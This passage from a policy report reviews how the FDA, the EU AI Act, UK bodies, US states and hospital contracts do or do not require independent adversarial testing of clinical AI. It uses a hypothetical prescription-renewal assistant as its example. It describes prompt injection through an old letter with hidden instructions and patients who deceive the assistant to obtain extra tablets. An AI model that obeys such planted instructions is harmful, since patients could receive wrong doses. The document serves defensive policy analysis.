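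FLARE-AI's broad scope suits clinical AI because it accepts a report about the old letter whether an attacker planted it or an honest patient uploaded it. Several existing forms accept only security vulnerabilities, so they might reject the patient's case. FLARE-AI's published sample report has separate entries for severity, how common the flaw is and what access an attacker needs, but none for whether a later check would stop the harm. A clinical tester would have to explain that in her own words.

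Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also say that it doesn't prepare submissions for particular regulators and that it may be harder to adopt for smaller developers, which could include many clinical AI companies. The recipients they list do not include hospitals, so someone would still have to contact every hospital that uses the renewal assistant.

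## Who requires independent adversarial testing of clinical AI today?

No law or regulator in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom appears to require fully independent adversarial testing of clinical AI. Some binding rules require developers to manage security risks, and those in the EU also let an outside body run tests. The most detailed requests for attack testing are in non-binding guidance.

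### Which tools the FDA treats as medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence about a clinical AI tool only if the tool is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a software function falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

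- it doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as lab results or treatment guidelines;
- it supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not a patient;
- it lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The renewal assistant fails the third criterion because it advises patients. An evidence-search tool for doctors could meet all four if it shows its sources and the decision isn't urgent. The agency reasons that a doctor in a hurry can't check the basis for a recommendation, so it treats software that warns of sepsis as a device.

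The FDA doesn't review all software that counts as a medical device. It chooses not to enforce its rules for some functions, including software that gives a doctor a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. One of its examples is a tool that suggests a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

The FDA's criteria for oversight depend on what the software is for, not on how easily someone could mislead it. A search tool that obeyed instructions planted in a document could still fall outside the FDA's oversight.

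In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way. If so, the FDA's advice on testing has had little effect on products like the renewal assistant. Utah can suspend its own rules for such a product, but not federal law. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* quotes the news outlet STAT as saying it isn't clear whether an AI can legally renew prescriptions without FDA authorisation.

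### What the FDA asks of a penetration test

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends that developers applying to sell a device include a report of penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system to find weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The report should cover the test's scope, duration, methods and findings, along with the testers' expertise and their independence from the product's designers. The developer's own staff can do the test if they are independent enough, but the agency notes that some cases may need a third party.

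Under the FDA's guidance, a developer that hires an outside firm to do the test should send the agency the firm's original report and explain why it left any problems unfixed. This makes it harder for the developer to present a flattering summary as the result. But the guidance includes no recommendation to share the report with hospitals or the public. After release, the developer should test again at regular intervals, for example every year.

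"Should" in FDA guidance means that the agency recommends something but doesn't require it. The binding rules are in section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which has applied since March 2023 to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Developers of these devices must submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities that emerge after release, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure, and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security. A developer could meet these requirements without hiring an outside tester.

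The guidance covers devices that contain AI. Its section on testing recommends testing misuse and unexpected inputs, which could well include a letter with hidden instructions, but it doesn't name prompt injection. A firm could examine the renewal assistant's passwords, network connections and update system and write a thorough report without ever sending the model a message. The February 2026 revision was a minor update to match new quality rules, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026). It wasn't intended to address language models.

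Under the guidance, a developer may decide not to repair a defect found in ordinary software testing because it is unlikely to matter, but may have to repair the same defect in security testing because someone could exploit it on purpose. This principle suits clinical AI well, since a wrong dose that appears in one conversation in 1,000 deserves more attention if a patient can learn how to produce it.

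MDIC, a consortium in which the FDA and other agencies work with the device industry, has published best practices, also voluntary, for planning, running and documenting penetration tests of connected devices.

### What the FDA may ask for later

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that it describes as neither draft nor final guidance. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes the FDA as acknowledging that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual method of testing a representative sample.

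The paper suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The renewal assistant would rate high on independence, and also on consequences if its list included blood thinners. But Covington (2026) points out that the agency hasn't said how much scrutiny each combination would bring or how the scheme fits its existing device classes.

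Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages of testing before release. A developer would first measure the product's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication on benchmarks, then confirm that it works in realistic conditions. The second stage could use past patient data, a trial run alongside clinicians or conversations with standardised patients, who are usually actors. Adversarial testing could fit into either stage. A benchmark could include scripted attacks, and an actor could hide the symptoms of a stomach ulcer, though an actor following a script couldn't adapt to the product's replies.

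The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026). Developers might repeat the benchmarks periodically and have clinicians review samples of the output. This seems reasonable for catching gradual declines in performance but riskier for attacks, because a patient who finds a way to get extra tablets can post it online the same evening, and a monthly sample might miss everyone who copies him.

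By early November the FDA had received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring tests against prompt injection. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment before sale. EU device rules require that assessment for most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so the renewal assistant would probably be high-risk.

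Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered components and inputs designed to make the model err. Prompt injection fits that last category, although the article doesn't use the term. The article also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. That should cover an honest patient who uploads an old letter. The article less clearly covers a patient who lies in his own chat, because he is an authorised user.

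A notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products, does the outside assessment. The developer chooses and pays it. Under the AI Act, the body can ask for more evidence or further tests, and it must run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the developer's. It can examine the training data and, if nothing else is enough, the model itself. Few outside testers get that much access. But the body doesn't have to attack the product if it is satisfied with the developer's documents, and it doesn't publish a full account of its tests. Its work is therefore closer to commissioned testing, though it has legal powers that a hired security firm lacks.

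None of these duties applies to high-risk clinical AI yet. An amending law in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules. The original Act placed medical devices in the second group. In December 2025, the European Commission separately proposed removing medical devices from the direct scope of the high-risk duties, so that any equivalent requirements would come through device law. Under that plan, Article 15 would not directly bind the renewal assistant's developer. Device law already requires manufacturers to take information security into account when developing software, but it doesn't describe attacks on AI models.

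The Act does explicitly require adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models. That duty falls on the company that supplies the assistant's model and concerns large-scale risks, so the company could meet it without testing how the model answers routine medical questions.

### The UK regulator

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates clinical software under its general device rules, which contain no separate requirement for adversarial testing of AI. The agency has worked with developers in a test programme called the AI Airlock to identify where those rules fit AI badly. In 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules.

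Under the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, NHS buyers have asked suppliers for a recent penetration test by an outside firm. The test has to cover a standard list of common weaknesses in web applications, so a supplier could pass without any adversarial testing of its AI model.

### State laws on auditors

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models, starting in 2028. California's AB 1405 provides for a state registry of AI auditors.

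Neither would require the renewal assistant's developer to commission a test. The company rents its model, so it isn't a frontier developer, and a registry doesn't oblige anyone to hire the people it lists. The Illinois audits might cover the supplier of the assistant's model, but an auditor checking that supplier won't see the assistant's drug list or find out whether an old letter can change a dose.

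### Accreditors, safety groups and medical societies

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, could have more influence than either state. In September 2025, it and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and researchers, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. Its seven elements include data security, ongoing quality checks and confidential reporting of safety events, but independent adversarial testing isn't one of them.

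ECRI, a non-profit that studies patient safety, put the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health-technology hazards for 2026. Such a warning can lead a hospital's board to ask questions, but it doesn't oblige developers to answer them.

Medical societies have asked for independent evidence, though not necessarily for adversarial testing. In a letter, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged Utah's medical licensing board to oppose AI renewals without a physician's approval until independent evidence shows that they are safe. The college argued that concordance rates alone don't establish safety, and that evaluators should also look for missed clinical problems, medication errors and unequal effects on disadvantaged patients. The college didn't mention deception or prompt injection, so studies of honest patients could meet all its requests.

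### What a hospital can put in its contract

A hospital can ask a developer for tests that no regulator requires, because the developer wants the sale. Goh and colleagues suggest that, before deployment, the developer document where the training data came from, the hospital's security staff verify that account and check the model for tampering, and a clinical committee oversee tests of its medical reasoning. They recommend testing the model on cases like those the hospital sees, and starting with a few clearly limited functions. If a model passes the early checks but fails a late one, they want the hospital to investigate rather than just reject it, because the failure may be a sign of a sophisticated attack.

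These checks would not necessarily include an adaptive attack on the finished product. To get one, the hospital could ask for clauses like these, with time limits to suit the product:

| Clause | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The hospital may appoint a tester, who works on a staging copy and may publish after 90 days | The developer can't pick a friendly tester or block the report |
| The developer obtains its model supplier's permission for the test | The supplier doesn't close the tester's account halfway through |
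| The developer hands over the original reports of all outside tests from the past two years | The hospital sees the bad results as well as the good ones |
| The developer gives two weeks' notice before it changes the model, its instructions or its tools | Someone can retest before patients use the new version |
| The developer reports dangerous flaws within two days, including any found at other hospitals | The hospital can check its own patients' records |
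| The hospital may switch off a feature at once and stop paying for it until the developer repairs it | Patients don't have to wait for the repair, and delay costs the developer money |
| The AI can take only the actions listed in the contract, and a clinician approves any change to a record | An attack that nobody foresaw can do less harm |

The notice period needs an exception for urgent repairs. Otherwise a developer that had fixed the 40 mg error would have to leave the faulty version running for another two weeks.

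A small clinic may not have the bargaining power to get any of this. A group of hospitals could negotiate together and share one report, which would also spare the developer a separate test for each hospital. The report would apply only to the parts of the product that all the hospitals share. A hospital that connects the assistant to its own records system would need to run its own test of that connection.

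### The argument over a mandate

One objection to requiring these tests by law is their cost. Blue Goat Cyber's *Medical Device Security Testing* lists penetration tests of simple devices from about $15,000. A test of the renewal assistant would need clinicians as well as security testers, so suppose it costs $100,000 a year. That is 83 cents per renewal for a service with 120,000 renewals a year, but almost $17 for one with 6,000, which could put a small company out of business.

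But the law could require the test only when a developer wants to stop having physicians approve each renewal. If a physician's review costs $5 and the developer plans to drop 90% of reviews, the larger service would save $540,000 a year and could easily afford the test. The smaller one would save only $27,000, so it would do better to keep its physicians. These figures are invented, but with real ones, too, a company that can't afford the test should still be able to sell its product by having physicians approve each renewal.

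The second objection is delay. Reason argues that regulation could keep a useful and inexpensive service from patients, and cites the Cato Institute's point that FDA approval of a complex device can take years and cost millions of dollars. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access and discourage investment. Patients do suffer when they run out of tablets because they can't get an appointment. But an adversarial test takes weeks, not years, and testers could do it while physicians were still approving every renewal. This would delay the developer's savings but not patients' access to the service.

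The shortage of qualified testers is a harder objection to answer. Few people have experience in both medicine and attacking language models. If every clinical AI product needed a test next year, developers would probably hire whoever was cheapest and quickest, and some of the reports would be worthless. The EU postponed its own requirements partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A legislature could start with the few products that prescribe or change treatment without a clinician's approval, and add others as more testers gain experience. That would leave AI scribes and search tools untested for some years, even though outsiders have already found serious flaws in scribes.

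Certificates can also become outdated. A supplier can update the model the week after a test, and the developer may go on advertising a result that no longer describes its product. The certificate could name the version and expire after any major change, but developers would then have a reason to delay improvements, including security repairs, to avoid paying for another test. A workable rule might let them release an urgent repair immediately and have it tested within a month. For smaller changes, they could rerun the known attacks automatically, which is cheap, and leave the search for new ones to the next annual test. The developer shouldn't be the only one to decide which changes count as major.
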